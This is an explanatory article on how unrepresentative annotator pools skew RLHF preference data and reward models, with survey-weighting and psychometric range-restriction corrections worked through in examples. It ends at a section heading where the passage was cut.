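# Statistical corrections for unrepresentative annotators in preference data

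## From annotators' choices to a reward model

Preference data are records of people's choices between a language model's responses. AI developers use these records to tune their models because people can often tell which of two answers they prefer even when they cannot state a rule for their preference. The annotators who make these choices tend to be a small hired group who differ from the people who later use the model or are affected by it.

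Unrepresentative samples are an old problem, and two fields have standard corrections for it. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, corrects for range restriction by estimating how strongly two traits would correlate in a population more varied than the sample. Survey science uses post-stratification, which weights each group in a sample so that its share matches its share of the population. Both corrections produce fairly simple numbers, such as a correlation or a percentage. A developer who wants to know how a model would have turned out with other annotators needs more than that, and how much more depends on how the annotators' choices are used after they are made.

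### One comparison, from prompt to tuned model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model that only continues text to answer questions. Second, they collect preference comparisons, in which an annotator chooses between two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Third, they tune the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

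*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that runs a chatbot for US high-school students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Suppose the prompt is a question about how to pay for college. One response explains merit scholarships, and the other explains the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for students from low-income families. A customer reads both and picks one, and the dataset gains a line with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

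Real projects often get many pairwise comparisons from a single ranking task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF on language models. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts.

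The reward model is itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. To turn two scores into a prediction, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

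loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88%, the loss on that comparison is 0.13. If it gives that choice 12%, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the annotator's ranking.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of this step, which implies that for any two responses A and B, the tuned model's odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where β is how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization*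 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the same loss, without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model.

RLHF is now one part of a longer tuning process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and annotators' tastes have little effect on that training. They use preference data for tasks that have no correct answer. In *Lecture 8*, for example, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better.

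### One score for many people

The college chatbot's dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information "hidden context" because it affects the choices but isn't available to the reward model. The model still has to give each response a single score, which combines the preferences of people who disagree.

Suppose that, of the two answers about paying for college, every high-income student prefers the one on scholarships and every low-income student prefers the one on the Pell Grant. If 80% of the customers who give feedback come from high-income families, the scholarship answer wins 80% of the comparisons. The scores fit best when the formula also gives 80%, which happens when the scholarship answer leads by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. If the students' preferences stayed the same but the two groups were equal in size, the lead would be zero.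 With 60% low-income students, the Pell Grant answer would lead by 0.4. Tuning can enlarge the difference. A lead of 1.4 multiplies the odds of the scholarship answer by four when β is 1, and by 64 when β is 3.

The share of choices a response wins in the annotator pool (all the annotators whose judgments enter the dataset) is the average of the shares it wins in each group, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied, so the make-up of the pool matters only where groups differ. If 70% of each income group liked the scholarship answer, any mixture of the two groups would produce the same score.

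With more than two responses, the relevant average is the Borda count, which is the share of the pool that prefers a response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to set each score. When the loss is at its minimum, the average probability of winning that the scores imply for each response must equal the average share that the response actually won. Otherwise, raising or lowering that response's score would reduce the loss further.

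The average includes people's choices but not how strongly they feel about them. A low-income student may need the Pell Grant answer to learn that college is affordable, while a high-income student may just find it dull, yet each contributes one choice. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical choice shares but differ in which response would do more good overall. Changing the mix of annotators cannot fix this, because it changes whose choices count without adding information about how strongly each person feels.

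Actual reward models also differ from the ideal average. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several annotators' judgments of a pair to the majority's choice before training. An 80 to 20 split then gives the same label as unanimity, and a different pool of annotators changes the label only if it changes the majority. Even when developers keep every judgment, disagreement may have little effect on the model's scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that score gaps were similar on pairs that annotators disputed and pairs where they largely agreed, including in reward models trained on all the individual judgments. So a developer could estimate the public's split on a pair correctly, train on it, and still get a reward model that scores the pair as if nearly everyone agreed.

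### From the population to the judgments

A pool is unrepresentative only relative to a target population, the people whose preferences the data are meant to represent. That could be US adults, a product's users, or everyone its answers affect. The college chatbot's paying customers are richer than college applicants in general, so a pool that matched the customers exactly would still rate the Pell Grant answer lower than applicants as a whole would. Choosing between these two populations requires a decision about whose preferences should count, which can't be made by statistics alone.

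Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the decision depends partly on what annotators are for. If their job is to extend the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for, the pool need not be representative, and one would expect annotators to resemble the developer's staff. If they provide evidence about facts, such as whether an answer is harmful, expertise and a wide range of experience matter more than whether the pool matches the population's proportions. Those proportions matter when annotators provide evidence of what a community prefers, or have some authority to decide on its behalf. Coyne puts InstructGPT mainly in the first category. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to "a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and researchers themselves, and did not claim to align it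 to broader human values.

After a developer chooses a target population, people drop out at every stage before the dataset is finished. Survey researchers have names for most of these losses, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) describe in *balance*, a paper on Meta's software for weighting survey samples. Coverage error comes from the sampling frame, the list or channel from which a researcher can recruit, such as the members of one crowdwork platform. That frame leaves out anyone who has no internet access or has never thought of doing piecework online. Sampling error arises because the developer approaches only some of the people in the frame, and chance makes that group a little different from the rest. Non-response error arises because some of those approached ignore the offer or turn it down. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not coverage or non-response error.

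Unlike opinion pollsters, developers also test applicants for annotation work and reject some of them. After a screening test, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Coyne, agreeing with the researchers' judgments less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant but did not rule them out.

The annotators who pass screening make up the pool, but they do not contribute equally. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, so annotators with different backgrounds may have skipped different prompts. The number of comparisons each annotator makes can also vary. The basic training loss adds up comparisons without accounting for who made them, so one annotator who makes a thousand choices has as much influence as ten who make a hundred each. A pool with the right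 number of women or retired people can therefore still produce a dataset with too few of their judgments.

### Ignorable and non-ignorable selection

Whether a correction can make up for missing people depends on why they are missing. Suppose a radio station telephones homes on weekday afternoons to ask which decade's music people like best. Retired people are more often at home, so the sample is too old and favours earlier decades than the population does. But among people of the same age, being at home in the afternoon probably has little to do with musical taste, so the station can weight the answers to match each age group's share of the population and come close to the true result. Selection is called ignorable when, after the researcher has accounted for the measured characteristics (here, age), taking part has no further connection with the answer. Sarig and colleagues add the condition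 that everyone in the population must have had some chance of taking part. If nobody over 80 ever answers the telephone, the station has no answers from that group to weight.

Selection is non-ignorable when the answer itself affects who takes part. A standard example is the *Literary Digest* poll for the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine sent its poll to about 10 million people, whom it found through its own readership, telephone lists and club memberships. From about 2.4 million replies, it predicted a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took more than 60% of the vote. The lists left out many poorer voters, who leaned towards Roosevelt. However, Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return the form. Weighting the replies by age and income would not have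 fixed this, since even among people of the same age and income, those who disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

A screening test that favors applicants who agree with the researchers can have the same effect. Among applicants of the same age and education, those who prefer the same answers as the researchers are more likely to join the pool.

### Three questions a correction might answer

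People who ask what a more representative pool of annotators would have shown may be asking any of three questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

1. *The average preference.* What share of the target population would prefer response A to response B? The answer is one percentage for each pair, the same kind of quantity as a candidate's support in a poll.
2. *The strength of a relation.* How closely does some characteristic, such as age, go with a preference, such as a liking for blunt answers? If nearly all annotators are between 20 and 40, the correlation in the pool will usually be weaker than among adults of all ages.
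3. *The whole score function.* What score would a reward model have given to every possible response, had it learned from the target population's choices?

Age can be strongly related to a liking for blunt answers whether or not most people like them, so answering the second question does not answer the first. The third question is the hardest. A reward model has to score responses no annotator has seen, to prompts no annotator has read, and Halpern and colleagues count the step from sampled annotators to a broader population of users as a further leap. Because all of a reward model's scores come from the same parameters, new labels on one pair can shift the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can even learn to rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator chose, because other comparisons dominate the fit. Even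 with correct population percentages for every pair in the dataset, a developer would therefore have to train the reward model, or have a good theory of how training responds to the data, to know what it would learn.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of how well reward models predict the choices of new annotators. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices correctly for annotators whose data they had trained on and 69.6% for the others. The drop is small, but the same company had recruited all the annotators through the same two channels and screened them with the same test.

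## Who the annotators are

To correct for an unrepresentative annotator pool, a developer first has to know who is in it. The most detailed public descriptions of the annotators behind commercial chatbots date from 2022, and the companies have published much less since.

### The pools of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19, about half, replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest had seven other nationalities. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

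*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the annotators for an early Anthropic assistant. They produced two sets of comparisons. For the first, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The researchers recruited annotators through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and took only US-based people from Mechanical Turk. A "select" group of about 30 regularly received high-priority tasks, while a larger group mostly did the harmfulness task.

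The table sets the survey replies beside approximate census figures for US adults.

| Group | Replies | Women | Under 35 | 65 or over | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 19 | 44% | 74% | 0% | 89% |
| Anthropic, select group (Bai and colleagues) | 28 | 46% | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| Anthropic, larger group (Bai and colleagues) | 115 | 52% | 25% | 2% | 64% |
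| US adults | – | 51% | 30% | 22% | 33% |

Only two of the 162 people who answered these surveys were 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of US adults. Respondents were also roughly twice as likely as the general population to have a degree, or more. Another Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), found the same gap in education among 324 US annotators, nearly all from Mechanical Turk. Of these, 66% had a degree, compared with 32.9% in the census. The pool was much closer to the population on race, with 79% of annotators being white, compared with 75.8% of the population.

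Other companies reported similar imbalances. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) reported that its annotators were more likely to be white and American. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, Google, 2022) reported too many annotators aged 25 to 34 and suggested that future work could correct this through broader recruiting or "some type of statistical estimation".

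### What developers have disclosed since

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents, up to August 2025, for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of its ten questions was how each company hires, selects and prepares its annotators. Chalkidis found nothing on this from OpenAI after InstructGPT. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote only that it works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference data. In general, the companies described the format of the comparisons better than they described the people who made them.

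Commercial contracts may partly explain why developers disclose so little about their annotators. According to Lambert, data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets that developers have released for their models. For the latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. The paper gives the share of annotators from each country but not their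 age, sex or politics.

Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to annotate Community Alignment, a Meta dataset (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They recruited through a data-labeling company, paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, and told annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. Other open datasets come from far smaller or more lopsided pools. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Peking University built PKU-SafeRLHF with 28 internal annotators, and describes another pool that was 89.1% male with a median age of 26.

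Developers have also replaced some annotators with language models. In this method, called AI feedback, a model reads two responses and picks one according to written instructions. Anthropic has used a version of it, Constitutional AI, since 2022. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 made the choices in two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, and it tends to favor its own writing. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, despite having the strongest models.

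An AI annotator has no age or nationality, so demographic weighting cannot make it represent anyone. Correcting for unrepresentative human annotators would change only the human part of the data, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the AI labs knows how large that part is for the latest models.

### Where the annotators come from

People on crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk sign up on their own and choose their tasks. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole: 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India, 51% were men, and about 80% were under 48. Women made up 55% of the American workers but only 35% of the Indian ones.

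Specialist contractors differ more from the public because they are hired for their education or profession. Their location also depends on the task. Of the annotators Wang and colleagues used for general questions, 57% were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Canada. For code, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. A model trained on all of these comparisons would therefore learn about code from a different population than it learns about general questions.

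The choice of vendor may matter even when the instructions are similar. Annotators from Scale AI mostly said that one response was clearly better, while those from Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer judgments, but Translated's annotators also had different and possibly easier prompts.

Volunteers are the third channel. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. They recruit themselves and need not give their age or education, so researchers have little to compare with a census. Volunteers can also influence a reward model without meaning to. Chalkidis describes how Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating users' votes as preferences, and then on the choices of paid annotators.

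Politics is the hardest characteristic to compare. The US census does not cover it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked about it in the surveys above. A developer would need to ask annotators about their politics and compare their answers with an opinion survey.

### Four stages of selection

In annotation projects, the losses between population and dataset fall into four stages.

1. *Platform membership.* The members of a platform, or the people a vendor can reach, make up the sampling frame.
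2. *Eligibility.* Bai and colleagues accepted only Mechanical Turk workers who had the site's "Masters" qualification. They had tried the general and international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though they judged this by spot-checks. Eligibility rules can't always be used to balance a pool: Ouyang and colleagues wrote that for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group. Instead, they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for.
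3. *Tests.* The agreement test for InstructGPT covered both rankings and flags on sensitive text. Ouyang and colleagues also scored the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, looking for about six points out of seven. Bai and colleagues did not test agreement. They read samples of people's conversations with the model and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics.
4. *Drop-out and unequal effort.* Some people leave early, and others do far more than their share. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, about 50 of some 300 annotators produced about 80% of the data, which means that each of them contributed on average 20 times as much as each of the others. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249.

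Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many people applied or failed the tests, and Bai and colleagues say only that they banned a small number for very poor work. Outsiders can compare the final pool with the population but cannot tell which stage of selection caused a difference.

### Carelessness and disagreement

Developers have good reason to test applicants, because careless annotators shrink the differences that a reward model is supposed to learn. If 80% of people prefer response A but a fifth of the annotators click at random, the share for A falls to 74%, and its lead in Bradley–Terry score falls from 1.4 to 1.0.

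The choice of annotators can change results substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistent answers were biased in a particular direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error. However, the new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. If inconsistent answers are more common in some groups than in others, removing those annotators also changes the mix of people.

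A test of agreement with the developer's researchers also can't distinguish a careless applicant from a careful one with different tastes. In a hypothetical test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 75%, one response is plainly better in 12 pairs, and the choice in the other 8 is a matter of taste. A careful applicant who shares the researchers' taste scores 100%, while one with the opposite taste gets only the 12 plain pairs right, scores 60%, and fails. Someone who clicks at random has a 2% chance of passing. The test therefore screens out careless applicants, but it also tilts the pool of annotators towards the researchers' taste.

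Both careful applicants would pass a test on the 12 plain pairs alone, but so would about 7% of the random clickers. The developer would therefore need more pairs, or repeated questions to check whether applicants answer consistently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies as other ways to reduce mistakes that are not differences of opinion.

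Coyne takes the testing of annotators against a developer's own labels as a sign that they are extending the developer's judgment. When a pool is meant to show what a population prefers, even high agreement among the annotators is the wrong goal, since members of the population disagree with each other. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programs by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to reach agreement and did, but few viewers would have agreed with their scheme, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman.

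It is unclear how much the screening tests narrowed the range of opinion among annotators. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously produce a more uniform pool. Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, below the 75% that OpenAI looked for, although the two companies used different tasks.

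Developers can also remove disagreement after annotation. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three were too far apart, they dropped the pair because they considered it too subjective or thought annotators had missed something. Suppose five students judge the two answers about paying for college. Three from high-income families give −2, −2 and −1, and two from low-income families give 2 and 3. The filter keeps only the first three scores, so the dataset shows a clear preference for the scholarship answer, and weighting the retained scores cannot recover the low-income students' judgments.

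### Which characteristics are on record

A correction can use only characteristics that someone has recorded. Ouyang and colleagues asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. Bai and colleagues asked about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability. Neither list includes religion, income or politics. Wang and colleagues publish only the annotators' countries. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* collected no demographics, so it cites figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole. Those figures describe the sampling frame and may not match the people who took part.

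The categories also have to match those in the population data. Each of the 115 people in Anthropic's larger group is listed under a single heading, with separate headings for "White or Caucasian" and "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish". Only one person is listed under the second. The 2020 census asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a white Hispanic annotator could be counted under both in the census but only under one in Anthropic's data.

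Finally, a developer needs to know which judgments each person made. PRISM, a research dataset from 2024, links participants' choices to their survey answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys were anonymous, so neither company could use its survey to identify older annotators' choices and give them more weight.

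## Correcting correlations for range restriction

A developer who can link annotators' survey answers to their choices can measure how strongly a characteristic correlates with a preference, for example whether right-wing annotators prefer different responses about welfare. If the annotators vary less than the public does, the correlation will usually look weaker than it is among the public. Psychologists encountered this problem much earlier, in hiring.

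Employers usually measure how well a test predicts job performance by its validity, which is the correlation between test scores and later performance. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one. But an employer can observe the performance only of people it has hired. If it hired by test score, those people all have high scores, and most of the differences in their performance come from other causes. Suppose the correlation among all applicants would be 0.50, and the employer hires the half with the highest scores. Among the people hired, the same test has a correlation with performance of only about 0.33.

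*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a rare case in which a psychologist could compare correlations in a selected group with those in the full group. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 soldiers to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. R. L. Thorndike calculated how well each test predicted success, both for all the trainees and for only those who would have met the entry standards used at the end of the war. Among those who would have met the standards, some tests had no significant correlation with success, and one had a negative correlation. Among all the trainees, every test predicted success, including the one that had a negative correlation in the smaller group.

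### Thorndike's formula for direct selection

When people enter a sample because of their score on the trait itself, psychologists use a formula that Thorndike published in 1949, drawing on work by Karl Pearson from 1903:

r_c = (S/s) × r / √(1 + r² × (S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and r_c is the estimate for the population. S and s are the trait's standard deviations in the population and the sample, which measure how widely people spread around the average. If S equals s, the formula leaves the correlation unchanged. If the sample is more varied than the population, as when a researcher recruits only people with extreme views, the formula lowers the correlation.

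The formula follows from a simple model of how a preference Y depends on a trait X:

Y = a + bX + e

The model makes three assumptions. First, the relation is a straight line with slope b. Second, the error e, which covers everything else that affects the preference, has the same variance at every value of X. Third, selecting people by X changes neither the slope nor the error variance, because it removes people based on their trait, not on whether their preference is unusual for that trait.

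In any group of people, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of Y and divided by that of X. The error variance equals the variance of Y multiplied by one minus the squared correlation. Since the slope and the error variance are the same in the sample and the population:

r × s_Y / s = r_c × S_Y / S

s_Y² × (1 − r²) = S_Y² × (1 − r_c²)

Squaring the first equation and dividing it by the second removes the two standard deviations of Y:

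r² / (s² × (1 − r²)) = r_c² / (S² × (1 − r_c²))

Solving this for r_c gives Thorndike's formula. A researcher can therefore use it without knowing how much the preference varies in the population.

### An example with ideology

Suppose annotators place themselves on a scale from 0 (most left-wing) to 10 (most right-wing). For each annotator, the developer also records the share of welfare questions on which they prefer the response that stresses personal responsibility to the one that stresses government help. In the pool, the correlation between the two is 0.20, and ideology has a standard deviation of 1.6. A national survey puts the standard deviation among the public at 2.4, which is 1.5 times as large. The corrected correlation is:

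r_c = 1.5 × 0.20 / √(1 + 0.04 × 1.25) ≈ 0.29

The correction does not make a small sample more informative. With 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from −0.12 to 0.48. Carretta and Ree recommend correcting both ends of the interval with the same formula, which gives −0.18 to 0.64 here.

A correlation of 0.29 also doesn't show what the public prefers on average. To estimate that, the developer needs the slope and the average ideology of each group. Suppose each point to the right raises the share of "personal responsibility" choices by four percentage points (a slope of 0.04), and average ideology is 3.5 in the pool and 5.0 in the population. The predicted average then rises by 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, for instance from 50% to 56%. If the population's average were also 3.5, with the same standard deviation of 2.4, the corrected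 correlation would still be 0.29, but the predicted average would not change.

Thorndike's formula corrects a correlation, but it doesn't produce the score that a reward model needs for every response. If one pair of responses followed the pattern above, the change from 50% to 56% would give the second response a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.24 points. But the slope on ideology may differ between pairs, and it is probably zero for most of them, such as two ways of fixing a spreadsheet. The developer would have to estimate a slope for each pair, predict the population's choices and train a reward model on the predictions, and none of these steps uses the corrected correlation.

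The prediction of 0.06 also assumes that the pool's trend continues among people who are scarce in the pool. If ideology follows a bell curve in both groups, about a third of the population scores above 6, compared with 6% of the pool, which is two or three people in a pool of 40. If the preference stops changing above 6, the average would rise by only about 0.04. If the slope instead increases to 0.10 above 6, the average would rise by about 0.09. Thorndike's formula assumes the slope stays constant, and two or three annotators are too few to show whether it does.

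Amazon researchers Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues make the same objection about hiring in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*. They point out that the usual corrections depend on strong assumptions about how a relation among employees extends to applicants the company rejected. They propose inverse propensity weighting instead. Post-stratification, another form of weighting, can follow a curved relation but still needs some annotators from every group.

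Individual choices also violate the assumptions of constant variance and linearity. Each choice is binary, so its variance depends on how evenly people split. The variance is 0.25 when they split 50 to 50, but 0.09 when they split 90 to 10. The Bradley–Terry model also uses an S-shaped curve, which is close to a straight line only where opinion is fairly evenly divided.

### Selection on something other than the trait

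Developers rarely hire by ideology. They hire by degree, writing sample or test result, and those may go with ideology. For such indirect selection, Thorndike gave a second formula, in which x is the trait, y is the preference and z is the variable that determined who got in:

r_c = [r_xy + r_zx × r_zy × (S_z²/s_z² − 1)] / √([1 + r_zx² × (S_z²/s_z² − 1)] × [1 + r_zy² × (S_z²/s_z² − 1)])

All three correlations on the right come from the sample, and S_z and s_z are the standard deviations of z in the population and the sample.

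This formula can reverse a correlation's sign, which the direct formula never does. Suppose a developer screens applicants with a writing test. Among those who pass, years of education correlate −0.05 with a liking for long answers, and test scores correlate 0.40 with both. If the standard deviation of test scores is 1.5 times as large among all applicants as among those who pass, the numerator is −0.05 + 0.16 × 1.25 = 0.15 and the denominator is 1.2, so the corrected correlation is about +0.13. The sign changes because education and a liking for long answers both correlate with writing skill, and the screening removed much of the variation they share. A real example is the test that seemed to predict failure in pilot training.

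The population in these formulas must be the group the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that wants to know how well an admissions test predicts grades among its own applicants. The school should use the spread of scores among those applicants, because the national spread would probably overcorrect. A developer may instead want to draw conclusions about the public, but only applicants have taken its writing test, so the indirect formula can only estimate the correlation among applicants.

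Selection often depends on several variables. The Pearson–Lawley method, which D. N. Lawley set out in 1943, extends the same reasoning to any number of them. The researcher estimates, within the sample, how every other variable depends on the selection variables and how much variation they leave unexplained. The researcher then replaces the selection variables' sample variances and correlations with the population values and recalculates all the other correlations. A developer could use the method for a pool that is narrow in age, education and ideology, provided some survey has measured all three in the same people.

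Two later methods deal with selection on a variable that nobody recorded. In Case IV, the researcher assumes that selection acted on people's real level of the trait, not their measured score, and affected the outcome only through that trait. This suits annotators in one respect, because their actual views may have influenced whether they signed up, while nobody hired them for their answer to an ideology question. Survey answers contain error, and selection on real views leaves that error unchanged, so real views have narrowed more than the answers suggest. The slope in the pool is then also too shallow, because, as Carretta and Ree note, it stays intact only under direct selection or perfect measurement. If 80% of the variance in the population's answers reflects real differences in ideology, the corrected correlation in the example rises from 0.29 to 0.40, and the predicted shift in average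 preference rises from 0.06 to 0.11.

Case V drops the assumption that selection affects the outcome only through the trait. It adds a correction for measurement error to a 1972 formula by N. D. Bryant and S. Gokhale, which uses the standard deviations of both variables in both groups. To apply it to annotators, a developer needs to know how much the preference varies among the public. A survey of a representative sample could provide that, but if it also measured ideology, the developer could calculate the correlation directly, without the correction.

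### How accurate the corrections are

The clearest test under ideal conditions is a simulation in *A Comparison of Three Approaches* by Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016). For each type of selection, they generated 5,000 artificial datasets of 500 applicants, with true correlations from 0.10 to 0.90. They then deleted the job performance data of everyone outside the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and tried to recover the true correlation.

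They compared Thorndike's formulas with two methods that treat the unhired applicants' performance as missing data. Full information maximum likelihood (FIML) finds the population values that make the incomplete data most probable. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) fills each gap with a plausible value, repeats this to make 20 complete datasets, and averages the results. The table gives the standard deviation of each method's errors, so smaller numbers are better.

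| Share selected | Direct: Thorndike | Direct: MICE | Direct: FIML | Indirect: Thorndike | Indirect: MICE | Indirect: FIML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| 30% | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 70% | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

For direct selection, the three methods were equally accurate. For indirect selection, the two missing-data methods were more accurate, probably because they use the rejected applicants' scores on x as well as the spread of z, while Thorndike's formula uses only the spread of z for those applicants. On average, the estimates from all three methods were correct, except that they were slightly too low when few applicants were selected. But individual estimates became so unreliable under strict selection that Pfaffel and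 colleagues advise against correcting when fewer than 30% are selected.

The narrowing in the ideology example is moderate by this standard, since selecting the top two-thirds of people on a trait would reduce its spread about as much. Sample size is the bigger concern, because even the strictest selection in the simulation left 50 people, more than the whole InstructGPT annotator pool.

The simulated data also followed a multivariate normal distribution, which guarantees linear relationships and equal error variance. Real data do not always have these properties. In *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, a study for the Educational Testing Service, Novick and Thayer (1969) concluded that the corrections were unsatisfactory even under moderate selection. They tried dropping the assumption of equal error variance, but this did not improve the corrections. They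 thought it more promising to transform the variables until the assumptions held.

Carretta and Ree judge the corrections more favorably. They cite a 1994 study in which J. D. Held and P. P. Foley used 147,288 US Navy enlistment scores to simulate selection of varying strictness, then compared the corrected correlations with the true ones. The corrections were less accurate under strict selection, but every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one. This is compatible with the less favorable assessment, because a corrected correlation can be more accurate than the uncorrected one and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

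Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, argue that the assumptions behind the correction usually fail. They cite a 1960 study by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in which test errors shrank towards the top of a high-ability group and grew with ability in a low-ability group. One plausible cause is that test scores have a maximum and a minimum. A share of choices is also bounded, at 0% and 100%.

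Schonemann and Heene would replace the correction with an experiment in which universities admit a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and see how they do. They find it a mystery that nobody thought of this for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, even though the wartime pilot study had done something very similar. Such an experiment would be cheaper for an AI developer than for a university or an air force, because the developer could hire a few hundred randomly chosen adults for an afternoon, without screening them, and check whether the relation found in its regular annotator pool holds among them.

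### The dispute over hiring tests

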